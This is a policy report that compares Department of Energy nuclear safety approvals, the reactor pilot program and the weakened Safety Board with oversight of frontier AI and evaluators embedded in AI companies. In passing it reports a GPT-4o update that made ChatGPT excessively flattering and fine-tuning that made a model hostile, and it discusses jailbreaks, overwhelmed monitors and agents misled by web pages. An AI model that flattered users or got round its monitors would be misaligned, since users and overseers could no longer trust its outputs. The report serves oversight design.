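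| Change | Who should approve it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New weights, as in a successor model | Federal official | The old test results describe a different model |
| Further training | Federal official, unless it stays within limits approved in advance | Narrow training can change behavior broadly |
| Longer-running agents | Federal official, beyond the length already tested | More steps give more chances for a serious error |
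| New tools | Federal official, unless the tool is of an approved type | The model may be able to cause a new kind of harm |
| Removed safeguards | Federal official, always | The safety case relied on them |
| More copies | Developer, up to an approved limit | More activity can overwhelm monitors and human reviewers |
| New class of user | Federal official | The risk of misuse depends on who has access |

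The amount of further training is a poor guide to its effects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original model gave none.

Ordinary updates can also go wrong. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The update had passed testing before release because OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off.

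Longer tasks and extra copies raise the total risk even if the model stays the same. Suppose that once in every 100,000 steps, on average, an agent takes a harmful action that its monitor misses. The chance of at least one such action is about 0.1 percent in a task of 100 steps and 9.5 percent in a task of 10,000. If a thousand copies each complete a 100-step task, the chance is about 63 percent. These figures assume that errors are independent, but copies of one model share the same weaknesses, so a single misleading web page might cause many to fail at once. An approval should therefore limit both task length and the number of copies.

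The developer could safely screen some changes on its own, such as redesigning a billing page, removing a tool, shortening the longest permitted task or moving the model to identical hardware. An official could approve a list of such exemptions in advance, as the department does for nuclear contractors.

Changes to the software around a model need more care. In July 2025, xAI's Grok chatbot posted antisemitic messages on X. The company attributed them to an update to the code that fed the chatbot instructions and said the underlying model was not at fault. Like the rerouted water pipe, the update affected a system without physically changing it.

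### What developers promise to reassess

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework applies to new frontier models and to some changes to existing ones. Examples include letting customers train a model further, publishing its weights and adding significant features, if these changes mean the earlier safety reports no longer reasonably apply. The framework also covers smaller updates that produce an unexpectedly large gain in ability. These triggers overlap with the six nuclear questions. OpenAI decides for itself whether a change meets one of its triggers, while a nuclear contractor makes similar judgments under a procedure that federal officials have approved.

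Anthropic's 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy used numerical triggers. It required a full assessment if a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed, which it defined as an advance equivalent to at least a fourfold increase in effective compute. It also required one after six months' worth of further training and other improvements had accumulated. Anthropic used calendar time for the second trigger because it had no good way to measure those improvements. In February 2026, it introduced a new version built around risk reports, to be published every three to six months.

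Europe's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, comes closest to the nuclear process. Developers that sign it promise to update the risk report they give the European Commission's AI Office when something materially undermines their reasons for considering a model safe enough. Further training, new tools and more computing power for reasoning can all do this. If developers are making the change deliberately, they must finish the new assessment before offering the changed model. They must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. The code includes the regular review of accumulated changes that the Safety Board wanted to preserve, but it does not require the AI Office to approve the result.

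Researchers have also looked for ways to keep a safety case current between formal reviews. In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues proposed linking a safety case's claims to measurable indicators, so that software could flag a claim when new data contradicted it. They tried the idea on a safety case about hacking. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could measure the effort needed to get around its safeguards and use the result to estimate the risk of misuse. If a new jailbreak reduced that effort after release, the estimated risk would rise and the developer would know to respond.

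Both methods depend on choosing the right measurements beforehand. A system that tracked hacking scores would not have flagged the flattering update to GPT-4o.

### Capabilities discovered after release

The six questions are most useful when someone proposes a change, but a released model can become more dangerous without one, because users may find better ways to prompt it or connect it to their own software. Davidson, Denain and colleagues estimated the effect of such techniques in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). Most of the techniques they examined improved test results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase would have. Any further training the techniques required typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. An official may therefore approve a model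 based on tests that greatly understate what people will be able to do with it a year later.

The nearest nuclear equivalent is discovering that an approved analysis was wrong, but an AI developer would find it harder to make the situation safe. A nuclear contractor can stop work in one building, while an AI developer may have to cut off millions of users at once, as Anthropic did when it withdrew two models in June 2026. A developer cannot withdraw model weights it has already published, so an official deciding whether to allow publication would have to leave a large margin for undiscovered capabilities.

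An outsider may also find the capability first and have no duty to report it. A developer that learns of the capability has a commercial reason to wait for better evidence, like the nuclear contractors who called their information immature. The nuclear standard would require the developer to act on a potential problem by notifying the official and restricting the model before completing its tests. During those tests, the developer could ask to keep the model running with a particular tool disabled, or for verified users only.

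Applying this standard to every new jailbreak would make it impossible to keep a public model in service. The nuclear process avoids a similar problem with broken equipment by not counting a failure as evidence that the safety analysis is wrong if the analysis already assumed that failure. A safety case for AI could likewise state how many successful jailbreaks the developer expects, how serious they might be and how quickly the developer will stop them. The developer would treat a jailbreak within those limits as a matter for ordinary repair, but would have to notify the official and restrict the model if a jailbreak exceeded them.

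## Federal approval under a presidential deadline in the reactor pilot program

The Department of Energy's safety reviews normally have no fixed end date. In May 2025, President Trump set one for a new group of test reactors. The department was to approve at least three, with the goal of each going critical (starting a self-sustaining chain reaction) by July 4, 2026, the country's 250th birthday. By that date, the department counted four that had gone critical. It still required federal approval before startup, but it had rewritten many of the rules that a reactor had to meet.

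### The order and the companies

In Executive Order 14301, *Reforming Nuclear Reactor Testing at the Department of Energy* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump wrote that the Energy Secretary "shall approve at least three reactors" in a pilot program outside the national laboratories. He set criticality by July 4 as a goal, but he required the three approvals, and he did so before any company had applied.

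He also presented the program as part of an international race, complaining that the government was "ceding the initiative to foreign nations". The Department of Energy's *5 Fast Facts about DOE Reactor Authorization* (2026) links the need for speed to the race for AI, which requires a lot of electricity. An AGI program competing with a rival state would put similar pressure on the people who approve its safety basis.

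Commercial power reactors need an NRC license, but Trump's order lets the Energy Department authorize a reactor instead if it sells no electricity and the department has enough control over it. The order treats such reactors as research. Edwin Lyman, a nuclear safety expert at the Union of Concerned Scientists, which often criticizes the industry, called this framework "legally dubious" in the group's *Breaking News Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives* (2026).

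In August 2025 the department chose 11 projects from 10 companies. The companies had to use their own money and sites, according to Nuclear News' *DOE fast tracks test reactor projects* (2025). They are legally contractors, but they are more like an AI company that brings its own model into a government program than like the firms that run the weapons plants.

The pilot program accepted a test version of the startup Oklo's Aurora reactor. The NRC had denied Oklo a license for Aurora in 2022 because of gaps in the company's account of possible accidents and of the reactor's safety systems. Brumfiel (2025), in *Trump's rush to build nuclear reactors across the U.S. raises safety worries*, also reports that Energy Secretary Chris Wright sat on Oklo's board until he took office. Oklo said it had kept working on its safety analysis since 2022 and would apply for an NRC license for its first Aurora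 reactor.

### The stages of approval

Under the Department of Energy's *Authorization Pathway for Nuclear Facilities* (2025), a company first signs a contract and a nuclear safety design agreement, which settles what rules will apply and how the company will analyze accidents. The company submits a preliminary safety analysis when the design is about half finished, then the final analysis and the technical safety requirements once the reactor is substantially built. The department's Office of Nuclear Energy approves each document.

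A federal team then does a single readiness review, and the Energy Secretary personally authorizes the startup of a new reactor. The company can't load a hazardous amount of nuclear fuel before that authorization. After startup, the company runs tests in order of increasing hazard, stopping at hold points until a designated official lets it continue. The company proposes the hold points and the office approves them. After the last one, the company can operate the reactor freely within the approved analysis.

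These stages mostly match the department's older process, and the added hold points are useful for a new type of machine. The bigger change is that the company can negotiate more of its requirements. It may propose an industry standard, an NRC rule or a standard it has written itself in place of many department requirements, and the official who approves the safety basis decides whether to accept the substitute. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a nonprofit that supports nuclear power, noted that it was unclear how anyone would determine whether two standards were equivalent.

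The department also gave its reviewers 45 days to approve each document or return significant comments. Only about 37 percent of the department's routine reviews would finish that quickly, according to the curve fitted to them earlier. Reviewers can meet the new target by returning comments instead of approving the document, but 45 days is still short for a first look at a new reactor.

The public dates show how quickly the projects moved:

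| Reactor | Site | Earlier milestones | First critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antares Mark-0 | Idaho National Laboratory | Preliminary analysis complete by February 2026 | June 4, 2026 |
| Valar Ward 250 | Utah | – | June 18, 2026 |
| Deployable Energy Unity | Idaho National Laboratory | – | June 30, 2026 |
| Aalo-X | Idaho National Laboratory | Final design review complete by February 2026 | July 4, 2026 |
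| Oklo Groves | Texas | – | August 2026 |
| Last Energy PWR-5 | Texas | Preliminary analysis approved May 2026, final analysis by October 8 | Awaiting readiness review in October |
| Radiant Kaleidos | Idaho National Laboratory | Preliminary analysis complete by February 2026 | Not expected by July 4 |

The first four criticality dates come from the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department Continues to Deliver on President Trump's Directive* (2026). The department mostly published totals for approvals. It had approved four preliminary analyses by mid-April, and its *One Year After Executive Orders* (2026) reports three approved final analyses by May 22.

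None of these announcements includes the date a company submitted its analysis, so we can't tell from them whether reviewers kept to 45 days. Last Energy's two approvals were about five months apart, but the company spent some of that time finishing its design and analysis. Antares went from selection to criticality in under ten months. That is less than half the time Los Alamos needed to get its new plutonium safety basis approved, though the building there is far more dangerous than a small test reactor.

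### The rewritten orders

The federal safety basis rule, 10 CFR Part 830, still applied to the pilot reactors, but it leaves much of the detail to the department's internal orders, which officials can change without asking for public comment. In the second half of 2025, staff based mainly in Idaho rewrote these orders for every facility under the Office of Nuclear Energy.

The department gave the new orders to the companies but did not publish them. The public radio network NPR obtained more than a dozen and described them on January 28, 2026, in *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules*. By NPR's count, officials had cut more than 750 pages, about two-thirds of the original text. The department counted more than 900 pages cut out of 1,500 in a larger set of documents.

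A page count is weak evidence about safety, because long rules can repeat themselves. The changes in content say more:

| Subject | Earlier orders | Rewritten orders |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation doses | Keep them as low as reasonably achievable, even when they are within the legal limit | Requirement removed |
| Critical safety systems | One engineer responsible for understanding each system | Requirement removed |
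| Protecting water supplies | Use the best available technology | Requirement removed |
| Radioactive discharges into public sewers | Prohibited, with limited exceptions | "Should be avoided" |
| Accident investigations | Required above a set worker dose | Required only above a higher dose |
| Security | Seven directives totaling over 500 pages | One order of 23 pages |
| Radioactive waste | A 59-page manual | A 25-page order with some of the manual's text |

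Some of these cuts have defenders outside the administration. Kathryn Huff, who ran the Office of Nuclear Energy from 2022 to 2024, told NPR that companies had often been made to reduce doses further than was reasonable, and that the dose principle deserved another look. But she thought the rewritten rules were clearly looser overall, and that the public should have been able to discuss the changes. Tison Campbell, a former NRC lawyer, pointed out that without the dose principle, a company could build thinner shielding and have its staff work longer shifts.

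The department told NPR that it had not removed any significant security requirement and that the requirement for a responsible engineer was an "unnecessary burden". It also said that its standards on keeping doses low "have not changed", although it acknowledged that they were no longer in the orders. Secretary Wright formally approved ending the dose principle in a January 2026 memo, but the new orders had apparently begun to drop it the previous August.

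Officials kept several important protections. The evaluation guideline is still 25 rem at the site boundary. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Safety Policy for Offsite Nuclear Facilities* adds a stricter design goal of 5 rem for the worst accident that designers must plan for, though only as an "aiming point". Companies may not replace the process for differing professional opinions with their own version. Under the Department of Energy (2025) security order, accepting a security risk remains "an inherently federal function".

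NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026) reported that the orders had appeared on the website of the department's Idaho office. The department told NPR this in February, in response to the network's Freedom of Information Act request. By then the companies had been designing to the new rules for months, and at least two had finished their preliminary analyses.

The secrecy was only partial, because the Nuclear Innovation Alliance had linked in December 2025 to the new authorization standard, which lists the rewritten orders by number. An attentive outsider could have learned that the orders existed, but not that "prohibited" had become "should be avoided". By contrast, the department had to publish a proposal before it could relax worker safety rules on matters such as welding and breathing equipment, because those rules are federal regulations.

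The department also reduced environmental review. Starting February 2, 2026, it excluded advanced reactors from its usual procedures under the National Environmental Policy Act, according to *DOE announces NEPA exclusion for advanced reactors* (Nuclear News, 2026).

### Reviewers who knew the date

In June 2025, before the department had chosen any companies for the pilot program, Seth Cohen, a department lawyer responsible for carrying out Trump's nuclear orders, met company executives in Washington. He told them that the safety officials would do whatever was necessary to keep the government from delaying criticality past July 4.

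The Department of Energy then wrote the date into its safety policy for reactors outside its own land. That policy lists two aims: adequate protection of workers, the public and the environment, and authorization of at least three reactors with the goal of criticality by July 4, 2026. The department's *Nuclear Safety Policy for Onsite Nuclear Facilities* sets a target of less than two years instead of a fixed date.

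Each company also got a "Concierge Team" to help it get through the process quickly. The team's members come from the Secretary's office, the department's lawyers and the Office of Nuclear Energy, and they report directly to the Secretary. The department told NPR that being on the team gives nobody authority over the safety reviewers. That seems to conflict with the policy for offsite reactors, under which the team decides disputes over what a rule means and requests to depart from the authorization standard. The official who approves the safety basis must agree, so the team can't grant a waiver alone, but it still helps decide what the company it is assisting must do.

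Only about 30 department experts and a dozen on loan from the NRC reviewed 11 designs, or roughly four people per reactor. In November 2025 the office emailed operators of university reactors to ask for volunteers, citing "anticipated resource constraints". The department said it only wanted to know whether academics could add useful expertise.

If a reviewer on loan from the NRC had an unresolved technical objection, the Energy Department's dispute process applied, not the NRC's. Final sign-off was up to Wright, whom Trump had ordered to deliver three approvals. Having the Secretary sign makes it clear who is responsible, but it also means that a reviewer who wanted to stop a startup would have to persuade an official with a personal stake in the date.

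None of this proves that anyone approved an unsafe reactor. Wright said in late 2025 that only one or two reactors might meet the deadline, which suggests he was prepared to miss it. Radiant did not expect to go critical in time, and Last Energy was still waiting for approval of its final analysis. But neither case shows that a reviewer refused to be hurried, because the companies may not have been ready.

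### What a zero-power test can show

The department described the start-ups of the Antares, Valar and Aalo reactors as "zero-power" demonstrations. In such a test the chain reaction sustains itself but produces almost no heat. The operators learn whether the fuel behaves as the calculations predicted and whether the controls can start and stop the reaction.

A short, low-power test poses little hazard because a reactor's most dangerous material forms mostly while it runs. Each uranium atom that splits releases energy and leaves radioactive fragments, so the amount of fragments depends on how much energy the reactor has released. A test at 100 watts for 10 hours releases 1 kilowatt-hour. A reactor producing 10 megawatts of heat for a year releases about 88 million kilowatt-hours, so it splits about 88 million times as many atoms.

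Those fragments also keep producing heat after the chain reaction stops, initially at around 6 percent of the reactor's previous power. That is about 600 kilowatts for the 10-megawatt reactor, enough to damage the fuel if cooling fails, but at most 6 watts for the test. The main remaining danger is an accidental surge in the chain reaction, which can kill someone nearby. In 1983 one killed an operator at a zero-power research reactor in Buenos Aires.

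A successful zero-power test therefore provides little information about the cooling system, the fuel at high temperature or how the materials age. The Department of Energy announced that the Antares test "confirms that the reactor can operate safely", which is true of operation at almost no power. In *Red, white and glowing blue* (Brumfiel, 2026), Lyman said that the tests should not be confused with a reactor that can produce electricity stably and safely. By late June, Valar had gone further than a zero-power test and was producing tens of kilowatts of heat.

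Aalo tested a "Critical Test Reactor", built to try out the core of a planned 10-megawatt plant cooled by liquid sodium (Patel, 2026, *Aalo Atomics' Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL*). The company's president said it took eight months to get from breaking ground to a chain reaction (Department of Energy, 2026). The construction was impressive, but the harder engineering comes later.

The count of four also depends on a generous reading of the goal. Trump's order set up the pilot outside the national laboratories, and the department's offsite policy repeats that condition. Three of the four reactors went critical at Idaho National Laboratory, so only Valar's meets it. Deployable Energy was also not among the ten companies originally chosen for the pilot. The department built and started new reactors remarkably fast however they are counted, but under the original wording it met a third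 of its target by the deadline.

Four startups without a reported accident provide very little evidence about the quality of the reviews. Even if each had carried an unacceptably high 10 percent chance of a serious accident, the chance of no accident in all four would still have been 66 percent (0.9^4). The department's July account and World Nuclear News' autumn reports on the program mention no accidents, but none of them is an audit.

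Oklo's Groves reactor is a better test of the process because it went through more of it. It first went critical in August and, according to World Nuclear News' *US test reactor cleared for operations* (2026), the department had released it from its final hold point by November 12. Oklo spent about three months in staged testing after the political deadline had passed. The department did not drop the stages because of the deadline. World Nuclear News' *Last Energy's Texas micro-modular reactor clears safety analysis* (2026) shows that Last Energy was also still going through them in October.

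### Whether the lighter rules were justified

The department's best argument is that the process is proportionate to the hazard. A small reactor contains less radioactive material than a large one, and a company that starts at almost no power can find many of its mistakes while they are still cheap and fairly safe. Isaiah Taylor, Valar's chief executive, argues that developers need real reactors to get the data that make later ones safer. The department also says it kept the safety standards and removed only detailed rules on how to meet them, such as fitness tests for security guards.

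That argument works for some of the cuts. A reactor that produces less heat than a toaster doesn't need a power plant's full emergency plan. But a low-power test can't justify weaker rules for a reactor at full power, or for the office's fuel factories and recycling plants, and the same orders cover all of these.

Detailed rules also help contractors, which the department does not mention in its argument. Christopher Hanson, who chaired the NRC until Trump fired him in 2025, told NPR that written requirements show contractors how to comply, and that removing them might not make reviews any simpler. Campbell worried that companies would unknowingly break other laws. For example, a discharge into a public sewer might comply with the new order but violate the Clean Water Act.

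Allison Macfarlane, another former NRC chair, was blunter about the combination of haste and political pressure: "This is how to have an accident." The tests so far have neither confirmed nor refuted her warning. She worried more specifically that the department's quick analyses would become the basis for building many commercial reactors.

In October 2025 the Energy Department and the NRC agreed on a faster route to a commercial license for designs the department had tested. The NRC would concentrate on new risks instead of reviewing those the department had already addressed. *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data* (Patel, 2026) reports that the NRC finalized a rule on October 22, 2026, allowing applicants to use analyses and test data from Energy Department and military programs. According to World Nuclear News, the NRC will still evaluate the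 safety of each commercial project independently.

A second regulator can sensibly reuse good test data, but reusing the first regulator's judgment is risky. An analysis that was good enough for a remote test site may rest on assumptions that fail near a town. If the second regulator treats the first approval as sufficient, it applies a decision made for a small hazard to a large one.

The lighter rules have also spread within the Energy Department. In January 2026, Lyman warned that they might weaken its wider authorization process. The department's general orders from August 2026 have the same single readiness review and 14-day limit for deciding on exemptions as the reactor program.

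### The same pressure in an AGI program

A government racing a rival state to AGI could keep every stage of an approval process but require much less at each one, without anyone having to overrule the official who signs. The agency and the developer could agree on fewer tests, or change a required safeguard to a recommended one. The official could then truthfully certify that the model met every requirement. Checking only for a signature would miss these changes, so reviewers also need to compare the requirements with those in force before the race began.

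Such changes would be even easier for AI, because the field has no equivalent of the 25 rem guideline, a familiar number that the reactor program's managers chose not to change. If an AI standard consisted mainly of phrases such as "adequate monitoring", officials could weaken it without changing its wording.

Trump's July 4 deadline was for criticality, which a company can reach at almost no power, so meeting it did not require the most dangerous work. Had he asked for three reactors selling electricity, the same deadline would have pushed companies toward full operation. A president setting a deadline for an AGI program could similarly ask for completed tests in an isolated environment instead of a public release. This would be less reassuring than it is for a reactor, because a finished model can be stolen or copied even if nobody has deployed it.

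The new reactor standard also contains rules for AI. It allows for small reactors that run with little human help, perhaps using machine learning. The company should give the AI more control in steps, testing the design, the safety analysis and the procedures at each step. The safety systems must be physically separate from the AI. An operator must be able to shut the reactor down without the AI and to follow how it makes its decisions.

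These conditions are strict, and several would suit an AI agent used inside a developer's own systems. The same document that shortened the reviews also set these conditions, which shows that a faster process can still include demanding rules. But a company can ask to replace them, as it can with most of the standard's requirements, and the approving official has 14 days to answer.

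## Who checks the approving agency

The Energy Department owns the nuclear weapons plants, needs what they produce, pays the contractors that run them and approves their safety bases. In the U.S. Code's *Mission and functions of Board*, Congress describes the Energy Secretary as "operator and regulator" of the facilities. The department also grades each contractor every year on output as well as safety, and the grades help set the contractor's fee.

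The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) checks the department's work from outside, and the Office of Enterprise Assessments checks it from inside. Neither body approves safety bases or can order a plant to stop.

### What the Safety Board can do

Congress created the Safety Board in 1988, after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl led lawmakers to question whether the department could supervise itself. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), a review by Congress's investigative office, puts the board's staff at about 110, to oversee roughly 100 defense nuclear facilities at ten active sites.

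The President appoints the Board's five members and the Senate confirms them. They must be experts in nuclear safety, and no more than three may belong to one party. The U.S. Code's *Establishment* also bars them from working for the department or having a significant financial relationship with it. Congress funds the Board directly, so the department does not control the pay of the people who inspect it. The appropriation for fiscal 2025 was $42 million, according to DNFSB's *Agency Financial Report*.

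Resident inspectors and other technical staff work at five of the sites, and the Board publishes the inspectors' weekly reports. It produced 249 in fiscal 2025, or nearly one a week from each site, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB stayed busy during fiscal 2025, report says* (2026). These reports are the public's main source on many of the disputes at Los Alamos.

The Board's strongest tool is a formal recommendation. Under the U.S. Code's *Board recommendations* (2023), it must send the Secretary a draft at least 30 days before the final version. It then publishes the recommendation for public comment, and the Secretary must accept or reject it in writing. A Secretary who accepts must carry out the resulting plan within a year or explain the delay to Congress. If the Board sees an imminent or severe threat to the public, it still cannot close a building itself, but it also sends the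 recommendation to the President, who makes the decision.

In *Nuclear weapons safety oversight in decline with Trump, Biden inaction*, a GAO director told Malone that the Board "operates with the power of persuasion". Persuasion has sometimes worked. In 2010 and 2011, the Board's technical staff confirmed whistleblowers' warnings about a waste treatment plant at Hanford, and the Board's intervention led to design changes. But the Secretary can legally reject a recommendation because of its cost.

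The Board's authority is also limited to facilities that the department operates for national security purposes. It therefore has no formal role in the reactor pilot program, where the department was under the greatest pressure to approve quickly.

### One member out of five

The Board needs three members to vote, and it has not had them since early 2025. *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025) reports that Acting Chairman Thomas Summers left when his term ended on October 18, 2025. That left Patricia Lee as the only member, and she was still the only member in July 2026, according to ExchangeMonitor (2026). In November, critics were still complaining that the White House had not nominated enough people to fill the Board, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026).

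GAO had warned that after a year without a quorum, the Board could offer only nonbinding advice. That year ended in early 2026. The Board's recommendations were never binding on the department either, but the Secretary had to answer them publicly. Before he left, Summers delegated some powers to the staff, including the power to require reports from the department.

A law passed for fiscal 2020 weakened the Board by stopping most members from serving past the end of their terms. A President can now disable the Board without firing anyone, by not nominating replacements. It also fell below a quorum under President Biden. An AGI program's oversight body would have the same weakness unless its members could serve until they were replaced.

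In October 2025, GAO officials told Malone they had seen no evidence that the vacancies on the Board had made the plants less safe, and the inspectors have kept working. There were also problems within the Board. Outside assessments in 2018 described a divisive relationship among its members and low staff morale. But by 2025 the Board had carried out 36 of 41 recommendations for better management, so it was improving when it lost its quorum.

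The department has been shrinking as well. On July 25, 2025, the Board asked for a briefing within 30 days on how the department would keep its plants safe with fewer staff and a new structure, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB wants to know how smaller DOE will ensure safety* (2025). Summers urged the department to make changes deliberately so that its managers would not lose sight of safety problems. The Board also wanted a further briefing every six months, but nearly a year later it had not received the first one.

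### Refused access in 2026

By law, the Secretary must give the Board "prompt and unfettered access" to the facilities, people and information it considers necessary. Every six months, the Board tells Congress which requests the Secretary has denied. In a letter of July 1, 2025, posted on the Department of Energy's website, the Board reported no denials. A year later, DNFSB (2026) listed eight denials and called the Board's access problems the most significant in its history.

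Several of the eight concern safety bases directly. The weapons agency approved permanent exemptions from safety basis requirements for two projects at the Pantex weapons plant. When the Board asked for the technical reviews behind them, the agency replied that the reviews were for internal use only. In Nevada, officials removed parts of the schedule for safety basis work before giving it to the Board's staff. They also stopped letting the staff observe regular meetings on safety bases there, and had not answered a request to restore access.

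Some of the refusals followed a memo that two senior department officials sent to the field offices on March 10, 2026. The Board attached it to a letter of protest to Energy Secretary Chris Wright (DNFSB, 2026). The officials told field staff to withhold draft rules and to send any request that might exceed the Board's authority to headquarters and the department's lawyers. They argued that the Board may review only standards already in force. Under that reading, the Board could object to a weakened rule only after contractors had started using it.

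The officials have a reasonable point about scope, since the department's sites contain many buildings that are not defense nuclear facilities. But the law refers to the access the Board considers necessary, which leaves the department little room to decide. Congress also amended the law in 2020, after the department issued a similar order in 2018. The amendment forbids the Board from publishing information about internal deliberations, a restriction that makes sense only if the Board may see that information.

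The Department of Energy (2026) told Congress that it gave the Board more than 3,000 documents in fiscal 2025, in response to 181 requests. That shows substantial cooperation, but the fiscal year ended in September 2025, before most of the refusals.

The Board's empty seats and its loss of access may be connected. According to the Board, some career officials at the department justified their silence by citing the Board's lack of a quorum. In late November, Neugeboren (2026) reported in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* that the dispute over the Nevada site was still unresolved.

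### Audits and fines from inside the department

The Office of Enterprise Assessments audits sites, investigates violations and trains staff. It works for the same Secretary as the officials it checks. According to the Department of Energy's *Fiscal Year 2025 Year-End Report* (2025), it issued 64 oversight reports that year despite "significantly reduced federal staffing". Most concerned security or cybersecurity, and 25 covered nuclear safety, worker safety or emergency management.

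Only two of the assessments examined how a facility had derived its technical safety requirements from its safety analysis and put them into practice. At that rate, the office would need about 50 years to examine each of the roughly 100 defense nuclear facilities once. It chooses its subjects partly by risk and also reviews the safety bases of major construction projects, so this figure somewhat understates its reach, but the office will never review most approvals.

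The office's nuclear safety specialists reported that some safety bases did not rest on strong engineering principles, which could lead contractors to choose inadequate controls. The office sends its reports to congressional committees and publishes those that contain no classified or controlled information.

The office also enforces safety rules under the Price-Anderson Amendments Act. Fines matter partly because the government covers its contractors' liability to the public for a nuclear accident. In fiscal 2025, the office's enforcement cases on nuclear safety, worker safety and information security ended in four preliminary notices of violation, two consent orders, two settlements and ten warning letters. When a case involves a weapons contractor, the office investigates and makes a recommendation, but the weapons agency, which depends on the contractor's output, decides whether to penalize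 it and issues any notice.

In 1988 Congress set the maximum fine at $100,000 a day for each violation, and the department has since raised it for inflation. In 2005 Congress ended the exemption for nonprofit contractors, but capped their fines each year at the fee they earned that year.

The annual fee gives the department much more leverage over a contractor than fines do. The company that ran Los Alamos could have earned a fee of about $63 million for fiscal 2014. After one of its waste drums burst underground at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, the weapons agency paid it only about $6 million. At the original maximum rate for fines, a single violation would have had to last about 570 days to cost the company as much as the lost fee. When the agency formally cited the company in 2016, it added no fine because it had already cut the fee. In 2023, it cited the laboratory's next contractor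 for failures in the plutonium building and again imposed no fine, because it had already withheld about $1.5 million of the fee.

These sanctions affect contractors but not the officials who approved the work. The 2014 fee cut came only after an accident that closed the repository for nearly three years. The department would find it harder to cut fees that much for a faulty analysis that had not yet hurt anyone, especially if the contractor was meeting its production targets.

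### The case for an outside regulator

Congress removed a similar conflict from commercial nuclear power in 1974 by splitting the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated the industry, into two agencies. The NRC took over regulation, while the Energy Department's predecessor kept the weapons plants and continued to regulate itself. Members of Congress recalled the split in the American Nuclear Society's *House E&C Democratic members question the DOE* (2025).

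In 1995 Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary asked an advisory committee whether the department's own plants should have an outside regulator. The committee recommended one for nearly all of them, and in December 1996 the department proposed transferring regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission over about ten years.

The two agencies then ran a trial in which NRC staff examined three sites as if regulating them, but with no power to enforce their findings. The sites were Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, a radiochemistry center at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and a storage pool for spent fuel at Savannah River. The NRC concluded that it could regulate such sites with few changes to them. A later Energy Secretary, Bill Richardson, reviewed the same trial and dropped the plan in 1999 because he thought the benefits did not justify the cost and the unsettled legal questions. None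 of the three sites built weapons, so the trial provided little evidence about weapons plants, where outside regulation would be most disruptive.

Supporters of outside regulation argue that an agency with no production targets can refuse an application without harming its own program. They add that it can apply the same rules to government and private plants, and that the public has more reason to trust its approvals. Opponents reply that many weapons buildings are decades old and would need expensive upgrades or a long list of exemptions. They also argue that an outside regulator might halt work that the President considers vital to national defense, without knowing enough about weapons to judge the consequences. In 1998 the Safety Board sided with the opponents on defense facilities, but it might have lost its own role if the NRC had taken over.

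The cost argument is weaker for AI because a new AGI program has no sixty-year-old buildings to bring up to a new standard. Its founders could put approval in a separate agency from the start. The objection about national defense would remain, and it would be strong for a program racing a rival state.

A separate agency does not automatically stay independent either, as President Trump showed when he fired the NRC's chair. ProPublica (2026) reports that Seth Cohen, an Energy Department lawyer, told people at a meeting in Idaho to assume the NRC would "do whatever we tell the NRC to do". ProPublica also counted 443 people leaving the NRC and 57 joining between January 2025 and February 2026. A president who can remove the regulator's leaders may get the approvals he wants while leaving the power to approve with the regulator.

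### Evaluators inside AI companies

In late 2026, two AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of the nonprofit evaluator METR had access similar to an employee's. The company compared them to the government examiners who work full time inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited publishing rights.

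OpenAI described similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the group to delay publication.

| | Safety Board's resident inspectors | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
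| Access | Legal right to what the Board considers necessary, though officials have refused some requests | Similar to an employee's, by agreement | Within an agreed scope |
| Independence of pay | Congress funds the Board | METR has said it takes no payment from AI companies for evaluations | Differs by group |
| Right to publish | Weekly public reports, without protected information | Yes, after any narrow redactions | Yes, after redactions and possible delay |
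| Power to stop work | None | None | None |

The Board's inspectors have a stronger right of access than METR's staff, because a law guarantees it, while a company can end an agreement. But METR's staff may now see more of Anthropic than the Board's staff see of the Nevada site. Anthropic's redactions apply to what METR publishes, after METR's staff have seen the material, whereas officials in Nevada removed information before the Board's staff could read it. The Board's staff therefore cannot judge whether the missing information mattered.

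Evaluators' pay is more complicated than the table shows. METR relies mainly on donations, although AI companies have given it computing credits and free access to models. Goodfire is venture-backed, and Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, invested in it in 2025. Even an evaluator that takes no money may soften its criticism if the company can decline to renew its access. The auditors required by the White House Accord have a more direct conflict of interest, since the companies hire them.

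The comparison with bank examiners fails on the last point, because an examiner works for a regulator that can order a bank to change its practices, whereas METR can only report what it finds. The Safety Board has the same limit, but it advises a department that must approve each new facility. At an AI company, the evaluators may be the only outsiders watching, and no official has to approve the release they are assessing.

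### When the client is a secret government program

If the government took over AGI development and classified it, an evaluator would need security clearances from the government it was checking. The Atomic Energy Act already lets the Secretary deny access to someone who lacks the right clearance or does not need the information. Since the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, courts have generally declined to review the merits of clearance denials. An agency could therefore remove a troublesome evaluator by denying clearance, without disputing the evaluator's findings.

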